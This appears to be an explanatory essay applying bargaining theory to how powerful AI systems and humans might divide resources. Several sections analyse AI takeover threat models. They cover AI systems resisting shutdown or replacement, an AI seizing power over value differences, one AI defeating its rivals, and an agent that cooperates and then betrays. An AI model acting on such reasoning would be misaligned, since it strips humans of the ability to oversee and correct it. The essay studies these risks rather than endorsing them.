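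### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have kept. In his example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Each would get $30 on average from fighting (0.5 × $100 − $20), so any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

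More generally, treat everything in dispute as 1 and suppose that A wins a fight with probability *p*, in which case it takes everything. Fighting costs A *c_A* and B *c_B*, measured in the same units. A's fighting value is then *p* − *c_A*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *c_B*. Since B gets whatever A doesn't, peace is possible when A's share *x* lies in this interval:

*p* − *c_A* ≤ *x* ≤ *p* + *c_B*

Fearon calls the interval the bargaining range. As long as fighting causes some loss, the interval has some width, so there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war, though it may be terrible for the weaker side.

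Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning a fight, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the prize. A would need at least 85% of the prize to settle, which leaves at most 15% for B. The top of the range for A's share is 105%, because B would expect a net loss of 5% from fighting. B would therefore accept a share of zero rather than fight. Nash's rule, with war as the fallback, gives B 5%.

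If B's floor is 20% of the total, no settlement is both stable and tolerable. Assuming that A's own floor is no higher than its fighting value, such a settlement exists only if

B's floor ≤ (1 − *p*) + *c_A*

Under this formula, B's floor can't be higher than its chance of winning plus A's cost of fighting. B's own costs don't appear in it, so they give A no reason to leave B a larger share, however terrible a war would be for B.

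The table shows the most that A would leave to B rather than fight.

| A's chance of winning | War costs A 20% | War costs A 10% | War costs A 1% | War costs A nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 95% | 25% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| 99% | 21% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

If A won't leave B enough to reach its floor, B's response depends on what the floor is for. If B needs 20% to live comfortably, it will probably give in and live badly. If B needs 20% to survive, it will fight, because even a 5% chance of winning is better than certain death. A would rather fight than give up 20%, so the result is war.

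### When a small share is plenty

Abundance makes a big difference if B's floor is a fixed amount. Suppose B needs 20 units and the total grows from 100 to 100,000. B could then get up to 15,000 units, which is 750 times its floor.

That figure assumes that a war would still cost A a tenth of the total, as it might if the fighting wrecked the economy. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so if a war always costs A 10 units, its cost falls from 10% of the total to 0.01% as the total grows. B would still be fine, because its 5% chance of winning is worth 5,000 units on its own. But if A were certain to win, A would leave B at most the 10 units that a war would cost A, however large the total.

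As A's chance of winning approaches 1 and its costs of war approach zero, B's share shrinks towards zero. If A has a 99.99% chance of winning and a war costs it 0.01% of the total, B can get at most 0.02%. With a total of 100,000 units, that is 20 units, exactly B's floor. If A's chance of losing and its costs both fall by another factor of ten, B can get at most 2 units. A larger total would lift B above its floor again, but for any total, a large enough advantage for A would push B back under it.

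### What could widen or close the range

A is risk-neutral in these figures. If additional resources are worth less to A the more it has, it will settle for a smaller share. Suppose its utility is the square root of its share, so a quarter of the total is worth half as much to it as the whole. War is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to A, but A can get the same utility from about 72% of the total. That leaves about 28% for B, which is above its floor of 20%. Risk aversion makes no difference if A is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, since war then carries no risk.

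Both sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. In Fearon's example, if each person is sure of winning the $100, each values the fight at $80 and no division satisfies them both. Optimism on the weaker side alone can prevent a deal. If B believes its chance is 30% rather than 5%, it demands at least 20%. A still demands 85%, so together they want 105%. The two sides could share what they know, but Fearon points out that each has a motive to mislead the other to get a better deal.

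Finally, the parties need something they can divide. Fearon thinks indivisibility is seldom the real obstacle, because states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have reportedly avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. But a lottery is a poor substitute for a party that needs some share to survive. A would insist on at least an 85% chance of winning, so B would probably end up with nothing.

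### Taking turns in the jungle

The economics paper *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a world without bargaining, in which a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, agents lose nothing by taking, and they can't team up. An allocation is an equilibrium if no agent wants anything held by a weaker agent or by nobody.

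The model also assumes that each agent can consume only a limited amount. An equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses whatever it likes best, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Suppose there are 100 units and three agents, A, B and C, in order of strength, who can each use at most 60. A takes 60, B takes the remaining 40, and C gets nothing. If the total grows to 1,000, all three get 60 and 820 are left over.

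A is certain to win any fight without losing anything, yet the others can get everything they want. The bargaining-range calculation left B with nothing in this situation because it assumed that A always wants more. Whether an agent this strong leaves anything for weaker ones therefore depends on whether it ever has enough.

The stronger agent has to be completely satisfied, though. An agent whose value levels off without reaching a ceiling would still take the last unit, because it would gain a little and lose nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption, the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They agree that the desire for wealth has no obvious limit, but attribute this to things like status and influence, which their model leaves out. An AI system that could use more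 hardware to run more copies of itself might have no such physical limit.

Under fairly standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is also Pareto efficient. In the example with 100 units, nobody can give C anything without taking it from A or B. Rubinstein uses the model to make fun of the way economists praise markets for being efficient. Weaker agents who know they would lose may also hand things over without a struggle, so an outcome among rival agents can be both efficient and peaceful even though C starves.

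Strength here can be nonviolent. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a textbook chapter based on the earlier article, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) mention seniority, rhetoric and charm as kinds of power. An exceptionally persuasive agent could therefore rank highest without threatening anyone.

### Balances that a single coin could upset

Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, also assumes that the strong can rob the weak without loss or risk. In his model, however, agents can rob in groups, and a group's power can depend on what its members own. He looks for a "stable set" of divisions. No group can force a move from one division in the set to another, but from any division outside the set, some group can force a move to one inside it.

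In the simplest case, a group's power equals its total wealth. With two agents, the only divisions that survive are an exactly equal split and one agent having everything, because an agent with even 51% can rob the other of the remaining 49%.

With three agents, even an equal division fails, because two of them can rob the third and finish with half each. The divisions that survive are:

- one agent has everything
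- two agents have half each
- one agent has half and the other two have a quarter each.

In the last case, the richest agent is stronger than either of the others alone. But if it robbed one, it could then rob the other, so the two poorer agents have a reason to ally, and together they are exactly as strong as the richest.

If wealth is power, a thousandfold increase in everyone's wealth doesn't help, because the power ratios stay the same. The balance is also fragile. If the richest agent has 50 units and the other two have 25 each, the richest can take everything once it finds one more unit. Jordan similarly wrote in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) that the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient allocation. He used a broader notion of stability there, which can support all efficient allocations for many kinds of power.

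An arrangement that leaves everyone with something is even harder to achieve when agents differ in strength. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A has built-in strength equivalent to 20 units on top of whatever it owns. The only balanced division gives A 40 units and B 60, which makes them equally strong. If A's built-in strength is worth more than 100 units, A can rob B even when B owns everything, so A always ends up with all 100. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) studied three agents with unequal built-in strength. They found that when power rises linearly with wealth, a stable set that leaves something for everyone exists only in special cases.

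In both the jungle and pillage models, superior force alone won't protect the weak. The models differ on abundance, which can solve the problem if the strong eventually have enough but may do nothing if they always want more. In both models, robbers also lose nothing by robbing, not even what their victims might have gone on to produce.

### Giving AI systems the right to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that trade could keep the peace between people and AI systems with different goals. Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The old system can't achieve its goals if the company shuts it down, so it has a reason to resist, and the government would presumably side with the company.

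They model this as a game in which each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and continues its own activities. In each cell, the first number is the payoff for humans and the second is for AI systems.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI systems** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

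This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Drexler's payoff table, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Promising not to shut them down isn't enough either. Salib and Goldstein argue that such a promise only transfers value from people to AI systems, so people would be tempted to break it whenever keeping it meant giving up a lot.

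One proposal is to give AI systems the same basic rights that companies have: to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. In the proposal's example, a buyer values some goods more than the seller does. If the sale goes through, each party's payoff rises from 1 to 3. Without a contract, each is tempted to cheat, since keeping both the goods and the money gives the cheater 5 and leaves the victim with 0. Rational parties therefore don't trade. If courts enforce the contract, cheating yields only 2, so both keep their word.

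Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract not to go to war would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. They rely instead on a huge number of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, because an attacker would give up all future bargains.

Suppose future trade adds *T* to each side's payoff if neither attacks. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000, so *T* must exceed 2,000 for peace to be the better choice. If each trade gives each side 2 units, as in the sale, that takes more than a thousand trades. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If *T* is 3,000, staying peaceful is worthwhile only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If *T* is 11,000, a chance above 10% is enough.

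Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are the same for both sides, but even when A is much stronger, losing B as a trading partner is one more cost of war. If trade with B is worth another 10% of the total to A, and A can't get that benefit by force, A will accept 75% instead of 85%. B can then have 25%, which is above its floor of 20%. B's own benefit from the trade doesn't make A more willing to share, even if B needs the trade to survive.

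### When the AI is better at everything

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of defeating humanity but can't count on it. A system that could reliably overpower everyone might not need anything from us. But they think the moderate category could be very wide because of comparative advantage. Even if AI systems are better than people at every task, both can gain if people concentrate on the tasks where they are least far behind.

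Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or 1,000 parts, while a person can produce 1 design or 20 parts. In the time each takes to produce a design, the AI could make 10 parts and the person could make 20. If the person makes parts and trades 15 of them to the AI for a design, both end up 5 parts ahead.

But the AI can make 5 parts by itself in 18 seconds. If the land, energy and materials that support a person for an hour could run the AI for more than 18 seconds, the AI gains more by seizing them than by trading, unless seizing them would cause it large losses. Comparative advantage gives both sides a reason to trade with what they own, but it doesn't give the stronger side a reason to let the weaker side keep its property.

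### What the AI thinks of our half of the world

The stronger agent may also care what the weaker one does with its share. Carlsmith discusses this in connection with "value fragility", the idea that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. People usually use this idea to explain why they would dislike a future run by an AI. Carlsmith points out that the AI might dislike a future run by people just as much, which would give it more reason to attempt a takeover.

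The bargaining model can take account of this. Suppose that A values a unit of resources in B's hands at *k* times a unit in its own, whether or not there is a war. The most it will leave to B is then (1 − *p*) + *c_A* / (1 − *k*). With a 95% chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, the results are:

| Value to A of a unit that B controls | Most that A would leave to B |
|---|---|
| As bad as one of its own is good (*k* = −1) | 10% |
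| Worthless (*k* = 0) | 15% |
| Half as good as one of its own (*k* = 0.5) | 25% |
| Four fifths as good (*k* = 0.8) | 55% |

So A can be willing to leave B a much larger share if their values are fairly similar. But similarity only magnifies the effect of losses from fighting. If fighting causes no losses, A leaves B a share no larger than B's chance of winning, unless A values B's use of resources exactly as much as its own. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Even if an AI system already got 99% of what it could hope for in a world run by humans, it might still take over for the last 1% if that were easy enough and didn't require anything it was unwilling to do.

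When a takeover is difficult, people can do more to encourage an AI to share. Carlsmith suggests they could care about how things go for AI systems, or set up institutions that guarantee these systems an acceptable share. Either would make peace more attractive to the AI, provided it believed the offer. People would have to give up little if modest resources gave the AI most of what it wants. A takeover that needed many AI systems with different goals would also be less attractive, because each would get only part of what they gained.

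Carlsmith is less sure that having many powerful agents makes value fragility less of a problem. An agent that wants only paperclips gains little from a universe divided between agents that want staples and agents that want thumbtacks. Many people expect a world of competing agents to turn out better than this, even for those whose values aren't represented, but he says he hasn't found a very strong argument for that view.

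### Orangutans

A LessWrong reader of *Gaming the Future* objected that voluntary exchange "hasn't been great for orangutans". Orangutans can do things that people can't, but they have almost nothing to sell us, and people have taken over much of their forest. The reader expected superintelligent AI systems to treat humans the same way, perhaps while following every rule of the system. The reader also rejected the hope that people would stay useful by working alongside AI, because human-computer teams are no longer the best chess players.

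The book expresses hope that people will reach an arrangement with AI systems in time, appeals to comparative advantage, and suggests that humans might be valuable partners simply because they are so different. This gives AI systems some reason to keep a few humans around, but a much weaker reason to leave billions of people with their property, since a few humans could provide much of the same benefit.

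Some animals do trade with us. In Bali, monkeys steal tourists' belongings and return them in exchange for snacks. But they mostly offer only to return what they took, so their success depends on being able to cause trouble. In the bargaining model, they are a weak party that can still make the stronger one worse off.

Another of the reader's objections applies even if humans have plenty to trade. People make systematic mistakes, so a far more intelligent partner could offer them deals they accept and later regret. A rule requiring consent wouldn't stop this. Somebody would have to work out which deals are good for people, and that is a large part of the alignment problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

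Competition among AI systems might protect people if each system needed human customers or allies. *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, another response to *Gaming the Future*, discusses Yudkowsky's worry that the systems would cooperate so well that they would in effect be one agent. People would then face a single, much stronger opponent, and the systems could get most of the gains from trade without them. The book warns that voluntary cooperation may break down if one entity becomes so large that the rest of the world isn't much bigger.

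### Creatures that can't make us regret it

David Hume imagined a similar situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), in which rational creatures live among us but are so much weaker that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that the rules of justice wouldn't bind us and that the creatures couldn't have property we had to respect.

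Hume thought that justice exists because it is useful to people who need each other's restraint, and that it would be pointless if nature gave everyone unlimited amounts of everything, since nobody would bother to say what belonged to whom. The abundance in Drexler's argument is less extreme, because agents with large enough appetites could still use all of it. They would still have something to fight over, and the weakest would have no claim to justice as Hume understood it.

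In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to derive morality from the self-interest of rational people who can benefit from cooperating. But he doesn't let the strong use threats to improve their starting position. Before bargaining begins, a person may not gain by leaving others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence.

The choice of fallback can greatly change each agent's share. Suppose A and B would have 50 units each if they left each other alone, and cooperation would add 20. Gauthier's method uses that peaceful outcome as the fallback and gives them 60 each. If the fallback is instead the war described earlier, with a 95% chance of victory for A and a cost of 10 units to each side, Nash's rule gives A 105 units and B 15.

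To explain why A should accept the less favourable starting point, Gauthier tells a story about slave owners who, to save the cost of whips and overseers, free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep a promise they made only because of the whips. People will keep an agreement without being forced to only if its starting point was free of coercion.

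That is a good argument against owners who want to stop paying for overseers, but not against an agent that can coerce others with almost no effort. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan accepted that if people are unequal enough, a peace agreement between them may look like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive.

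Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't cover animals, or people whose disabilities prevent them from contributing. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the theory, because those who can't bargain need justice most. This is a strong objection to Gauthier's account of what we owe each other, but it doesn't change what a purely self-interested agent would do.

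The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave a more practical reply. He argued that whether someone can contribute depends partly on which form of cooperation the others have chosen, much as a small child can join in a simple card game but not in bridge. While AI systems still need people, those who design an economy could try to keep it one in which humans can contribute. However, the stronger agents might later prefer a form of cooperation in which humans can't.

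## What happens to a settlement when power shifts

A division of resources that suits two rivals today may not suit them once one has grown stronger. If both can see the change coming, the side that will become weaker has a reason to fight before it does. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the side that will be stronger can't make a binding promise now not to use that strength later.

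### One unit today and one tomorrow

Suppose A and B have one unit to divide today and another tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. B's probability of winning a fight is 0.8 today but only 0.05 tomorrow. Both sides lose 0.1 if they fight, whichever day it is.

Fighting today gives B an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole unit today. Tomorrow A could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from a fight, so A will leave B no more than 0.15. B therefore attacks, because peace would give it at most 1.15.

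The war leaves A with an average of 0.3 and wastes 0.2. If B instead took the whole unit today and 0.6 tomorrow, B would have 1.6 and A would have 0.4, which is better for both. A would promise today to accept this split, but B has no reason to believe the promise because A could get 0.85 by force tomorrow.

If B's chance of winning today were 0.5, fighting would give it only 0.9, so B would keep the peace. The break-even chance is 0.625.

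Fearon emphasises that B, the declining side, fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by A. The two sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly in this example, so being more open about their intentions wouldn't help. Wars of this kind may be common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

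B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting tomorrow rather than accepting a smaller share, A would gain nothing by demanding more, and B could safely wait. But tomorrow B would rather take 0.15 than fight a war it would almost certainly lose.

Abundance can make matters worse if it arrives after power has shifted. Suppose tomorrow's total is 10 units instead of 1, and a war still costs each side 0.1. B should then attack even if its chance of winning today is only 16%, because one unit today can't make up for losing nearly all of tomorrow's ten. If a war cost each side a tenth of everything at stake, the break-even chance would still be only about a third. These figures assume that B wants as much as it can get; if one unit is enough, B already has what it needs without fighting.

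### How fast is too fast?

Powell showed more generally that peace fails when the amount one party can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount a war would waste. In the example, the amount A can secure rises by 0.55, from 0.3 today to 0.85 tomorrow, while the surplus is only 0.2.

If the parties care about the long-term future and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of what they are dividing, a sudden rise of more than 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to start one.

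A can make its rise harmless by splitting it into small steps only if the steps are also slow. Suppose A and B discount the future by 5% a year, and count the value of everything they will ever divide as 1. Fighting now gives B 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If A's rise takes *T* years, the most B can get from peace is everything until then and 14.5% afterwards, which is worth 1 − 0.855*e*^(−0.05*T*). B does better by fighting unless the rise takes at least 22 years, so a rise that takes a few months is far too quick, however many steps it has.

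The problem is easier to solve when war would be more destructive. If fighting destroyed more than about 43% of everything, B would do better to accept A's best offer than to fight, no matter how fast A was gaining power.

### When a rumour is enough

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes the same danger in a race to build AI. If one project seems close to an AI system that could take over the world, others have an interest in destroying it first, and several of them have nuclear weapons. The chapter calls this "first-strike instability". It adds that the danger would exist even if nobody could build such a system, as long as people believed somebody was about to.

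In the two-period example, suppose B currently gets 0.8 of a unit in each period and thinks A might make a breakthrough overnight that would cut B's share to 0.15. If A offers no concessions, B should attack when it puts the chance of a breakthrough above about 15%. If A gives B the whole unit today and the best terms A would accept tomorrow, the threshold rises to 53%. But A may see no reason to concede that much if it knows that no breakthrough is coming.

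*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to states and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, but Fearon calls a war against a rising rival preventive. He reserves "preemptive" for cases where striking first improves a side's chance of winning.

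He illustrates the second kind with a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B each have a 65% chance of winning if they attack first, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Each can then expect 0.55 of the total from attacking first, and will keep the peace only if a settlement gives them at least that much. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the whole, so no division is stable, even though a fair split would be better for both than a war. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate later.

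Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large explain many real wars. Europe's leaders strongly believed in 1914 that striking first would help them, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. Conflict between software agents might come closer to the extreme case if an attack could disable a rival in seconds and leave it no way to respond.

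Rivals can also have reason to fight when keeping the peace requires expensive defences. Suppose A and B split each period's unit equally but must each spend 0.15 on defences, leaving 0.35 each. A war that either side was equally likely to win, and that destroyed a fifth of everything, would give each an average of 0.4 per period, because the winner could stop spending on defences. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence for decades without attacking.

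### Whether there will be several powers

Bargaining requires at least two powerful parties. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask under what conditions one AI system would defeat all the others before they could protect themselves. They assume that the systems seek power and that a defence, once finished, works against every attack.

Three lengths of time determine the result in their simplest model. The attack time is how long the first system needs to prepare an attack, the defence time is how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and the lag is how far the second is behind the first. One system takes over if

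attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose a defence takes 3 days. If the second system is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the first system wins on day 6, long before the defence would be ready on day 63. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the second system is safe on day 18 and both survive. Each system also needs time to develop after its creation before it can attack or defend, but this doesn't affect the outcome as long as it is the same for both.

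In a second version of the model, the leader weighs its chance of success against what it would lose by failing before it decides whether to attack. If it would lose nothing, even a tiny chance of success is enough for it to attack. A system that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has less reason to attack, because while it prepares, a rival that is ahead might strike. Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive, since the attacker must beat them all. An attacker with a 90% chance against each of ten rivals has only a 35% chance of beating all ten, if the results are independent.

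Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with several AI powers than with one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner has a 10% chance of being friendly, while about 10% of the systems in a large population would be friendly. But systems built with similar methods may go wrong in the same way. Even if they didn't, the friendly systems would start with a tenth of the power and would have to keep it.

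The model assumes that the systems can't bargain. This explains why *The Polarity Problem* recommends keeping them uncertain about each other's capabilities, although uncertainty is one of the main causes of war in Fearon's theory. Uncertainty can discourage an attacker, but it also makes it harder to find a deal both sides would accept. Which effect is larger depends on whether the systems could trust a deal, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think they usually couldn't. Concessions by the weaker system would make the leader stronger and give it even more reason to attack.

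### Losing a little each year

Concessions that strengthen the other side don't always lead to war. In 1996, Fearon analysed two states bargaining over territory that also gives military strength. According to Powell, Fearon found that the states never fight if a small change in territory always causes only a small change in strength. The growing state demands a little more each time, and the other gives way.

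A shrinking state can lose all its territory without a war. Suppose A and B start with half of the territory each, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share. They discount the future by 5% a year, and a war would cost B a tenth of the value of the whole territory. A can then demand another half a percentage point of the territory every year without provoking a war. After 80 years B has 10% left. At that point a war would cost B as much as it could expect to gain, so A can take the rest.

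B gets at least what it could expect from fighting at every step, and A never has to fight, yet B ends up with nothing. If B needs 20% to survive, it has to stop the process before its share falls below that, and it has the best chance of resisting at the beginning, when the demands still look trivial.

War becomes possible again if one concession is especially valuable. Powell's examples include a mountain pass or river that gives its owner a military advantage. When fighting would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, war is certain only if handing over the pass would raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Control of a chip factory might have a similar effect among AI agents.

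### Truces

Political philosophers call a peace that rests on a balance of forces a modus vivendi. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls compared it to a treaty between two states that would each pursue their own goals at the other's expense if conditions changed. The Peace of Augsburg between Catholics and Lutherans was a truce of this kind.

Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same basic rules, each for their own moral reasons. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that he expected this to last longer because people who believe in the rules will keep supporting them when their own circumstances or the distribution of political power changes.

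In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the philosopher John Gray defends the truce. He argues that there are many good ways to live, that some of them conflict, and that better reasoning won't remove the conflict. He concludes that people should look for terms on which different ways of life can coexist, rather than wait for a consensus on justice. These terms will need adjusting as circumstances change, but people with very different values still have reasons to want peace.

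Ferrara objects in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* that Gray misreads Rawls, who offered the overlapping consensus as an ideal to work towards or a standard for judging societies. If Ferrara is right, Gray and Rawls are partly answering different questions. Gray may be right about which settlement is available now, and Rawls may still be right that it won't survive a large shift in power.

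A better reply to Rawls comes from political science. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties accept losing an election because they expect a chance of winning later ones. Self-interest can therefore keep a settlement going as long as power shifts back and forth. The reply fails if one side expects to keep getting stronger indefinitely, which is what people worry about with AI.

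Rawls thought that a truce could grow into something better as people got used to it and came to value it. That change may depend on human psychology. Few people cooperate sincerely for decades and then betray their partners as soon as they would benefit. An artificial agent might do so, unless its developers had given it some attachment to the rules themselves.

### Growing without trespassing

A party can also become dominant without threatening anyone or breaking a rule. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15% and turned a marginal country into a leading military power. A similar acceleration could take a country that now has 15% to something like 95%. Britain also used force abroad, but much of its advantage came from growing faster than everyone else.

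Space offers an easier way to do this, because nobody owns most of what is there. The Sun produces more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so an agent that captured a millionth of it would have more than a thousand times as much as the whole planet receives. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim such resources and make its lead permanent without military action.

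A rule against crossing boundaries doesn't prevent A from claiming an empty asteroid, since nobody is there. B keeps everything it had, but its chance of winning a war may fall from 50% to 5%. After that, B's property is safe only if A chooses to respect it. B can foresee this, so a legal claim on an asteroid could give it the same reason to attack as an arms programme would.

A party's power isn't proportional to its size. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. If defending remains much easier than attacking, a small party can ignore a rich neighbour. A reliable missile defence could remove a small party's protection without any change in wealth.

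### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that the economy, culture and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people to function. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Because people can bargain, strike or refuse to fight, they have some control even where they have no vote.

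If AI systems take over most of this work, the same institutions can function without people's cooperation. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI labour gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers may use their wealth to lobby for favourable laws, which then speed up the replacement of workers elsewhere.

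All of this can happen without a boundary violation or an AI system that is misaligned in the usual sense. Even if every system does what its owner asks, owners who refuse to hand over more decisions to their systems lose to owners who agree.

If people own the AI companies, they could live on their investments, growing richer as wages disappear, and still vote, for as long as governments enforce property rights and count the votes. In the bargaining model, A leaves B a share because B could win a fight or harm A in one, or because A values trading with B. Workers have such leverage when they can stop the economy by staying at home. Shareholders who contribute nothing else lack that leverage and depend on officials, courts and police, and eventually perhaps on AI systems doing those jobs.

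The argument explains how people could lose leverage more convincingly than it shows that they would fail to react. Governments have taxed and broken up powerful companies before, usually with public support. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues would reply that public pressure would also lose force.

### What competition selects for

Even agents that always respect each other's property may fare very differently over time. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. A invests everything and grows by 10% a year, while B spends a little on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. A has about 71% of the total after one century and about 99% after five.

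Assadi considers an extreme version in which civilisation spreads through space. Agents that use all their resources to copy themselves gradually outcompete agents that use some for anything else. He calls such a future "evolutionary", meaning competition has led to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people on the same land and tended to win fights over it.

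In a related argument, one agent cares only about the distant future, while another also cares about norms such as keeping promises and respecting boundaries. The first can do everything the second does, including building a reputation for honesty, but it can also cheat when that is safe and to its advantage. Other things being equal, the distant future will end up closer to what the first agent wants.

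Even so, decent agents don't always lose. An agent that keeps its promises can save just as much as one that doesn't, so it falls behind only where its norms require it to give something up. If other agents can recognise honest partners and prefer to trade with them, the extra trade may make up for what honest agents give up. Selection is a serious danger when cheating is hard to detect or when the winners no longer need partners.

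Assadi names three conditions that could stop the process. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Many separate powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each community could live as it likes without being conquered. He finds it difficult to see how the process could stop without at least one of these. If each had a 50% chance of coming about when the others had failed, the chance of having none would be 12.5%.

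The third condition may not be enough when the agents are competing for something nobody owns yet. Strong defences let B keep its own galaxy, but they also let A keep every galaxy it reaches first.

### Renewing, sharing and slowing down

One remedy is to let agreements expire. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's proposal that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, on the grounds that the earth belongs to the living. It also describes Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought them into force four years after that. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

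Expiry dates are useful when nobody yet knows what good terms would be, as with the rights of AI systems, but less so when the imbalance of power is growing. When the agreement lapses, the parties bargain again from their new positions, and the weaker one gets less. In the two-period example, B attacks today because it expects to renegotiate tomorrow. *Gaming the Future* recommends "continuously renegotiated frameworks" among ever more intelligent agents. These would help the terms keep up with changes in power but wouldn't protect a party that keeps getting weaker.

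An agreement that fixes the shares in advance can fail when one side grows stronger. If it promises each side 0.5 tomorrow but A can get 0.85 by fighting, A will break it. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence alone in return for credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Those promises would be hard to make credible, because the United States would make them before it became strong enough to ignore them.

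A share of power is more reliable than a share of income. Suppose A agrees today to hand over some of the sources of its future strength, so that B's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.4 instead of 0.05. A will then leave B up to 0.5 tomorrow. If B also receives the whole unit today, it gets 1.5 in total, as much as it would from attacking. A gets 0.5, compared with 0.3 from a war, so it benefits from limiting itself. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory gave some to their rivals, which kept the balance of power from shifting too far. For AI developers, the equivalent might be sharing chips or models rather than profits, though this would also give more actors dangerous capabilities.

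Such agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit. Forethought proposes rules on space resources that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. A government that doubts it will lead has a reason to sign. The eventual leader will still be tempted to withdraw, but it would have to do so while only slightly ahead.

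The last remedy is to slow growth, for example by agreeing on how many chips or power stations each country may build per year. Forethought thinks that most political leaders would welcome this, because they could easily lose power if the economy doubled every six months. Cooperation could then work like a repeated game, in which each country keeps to its limit as long as the other does. Assadi describes a small-scale success in the Turkish fishing town of Alanya, where the fishers limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced these rules without help from the state.

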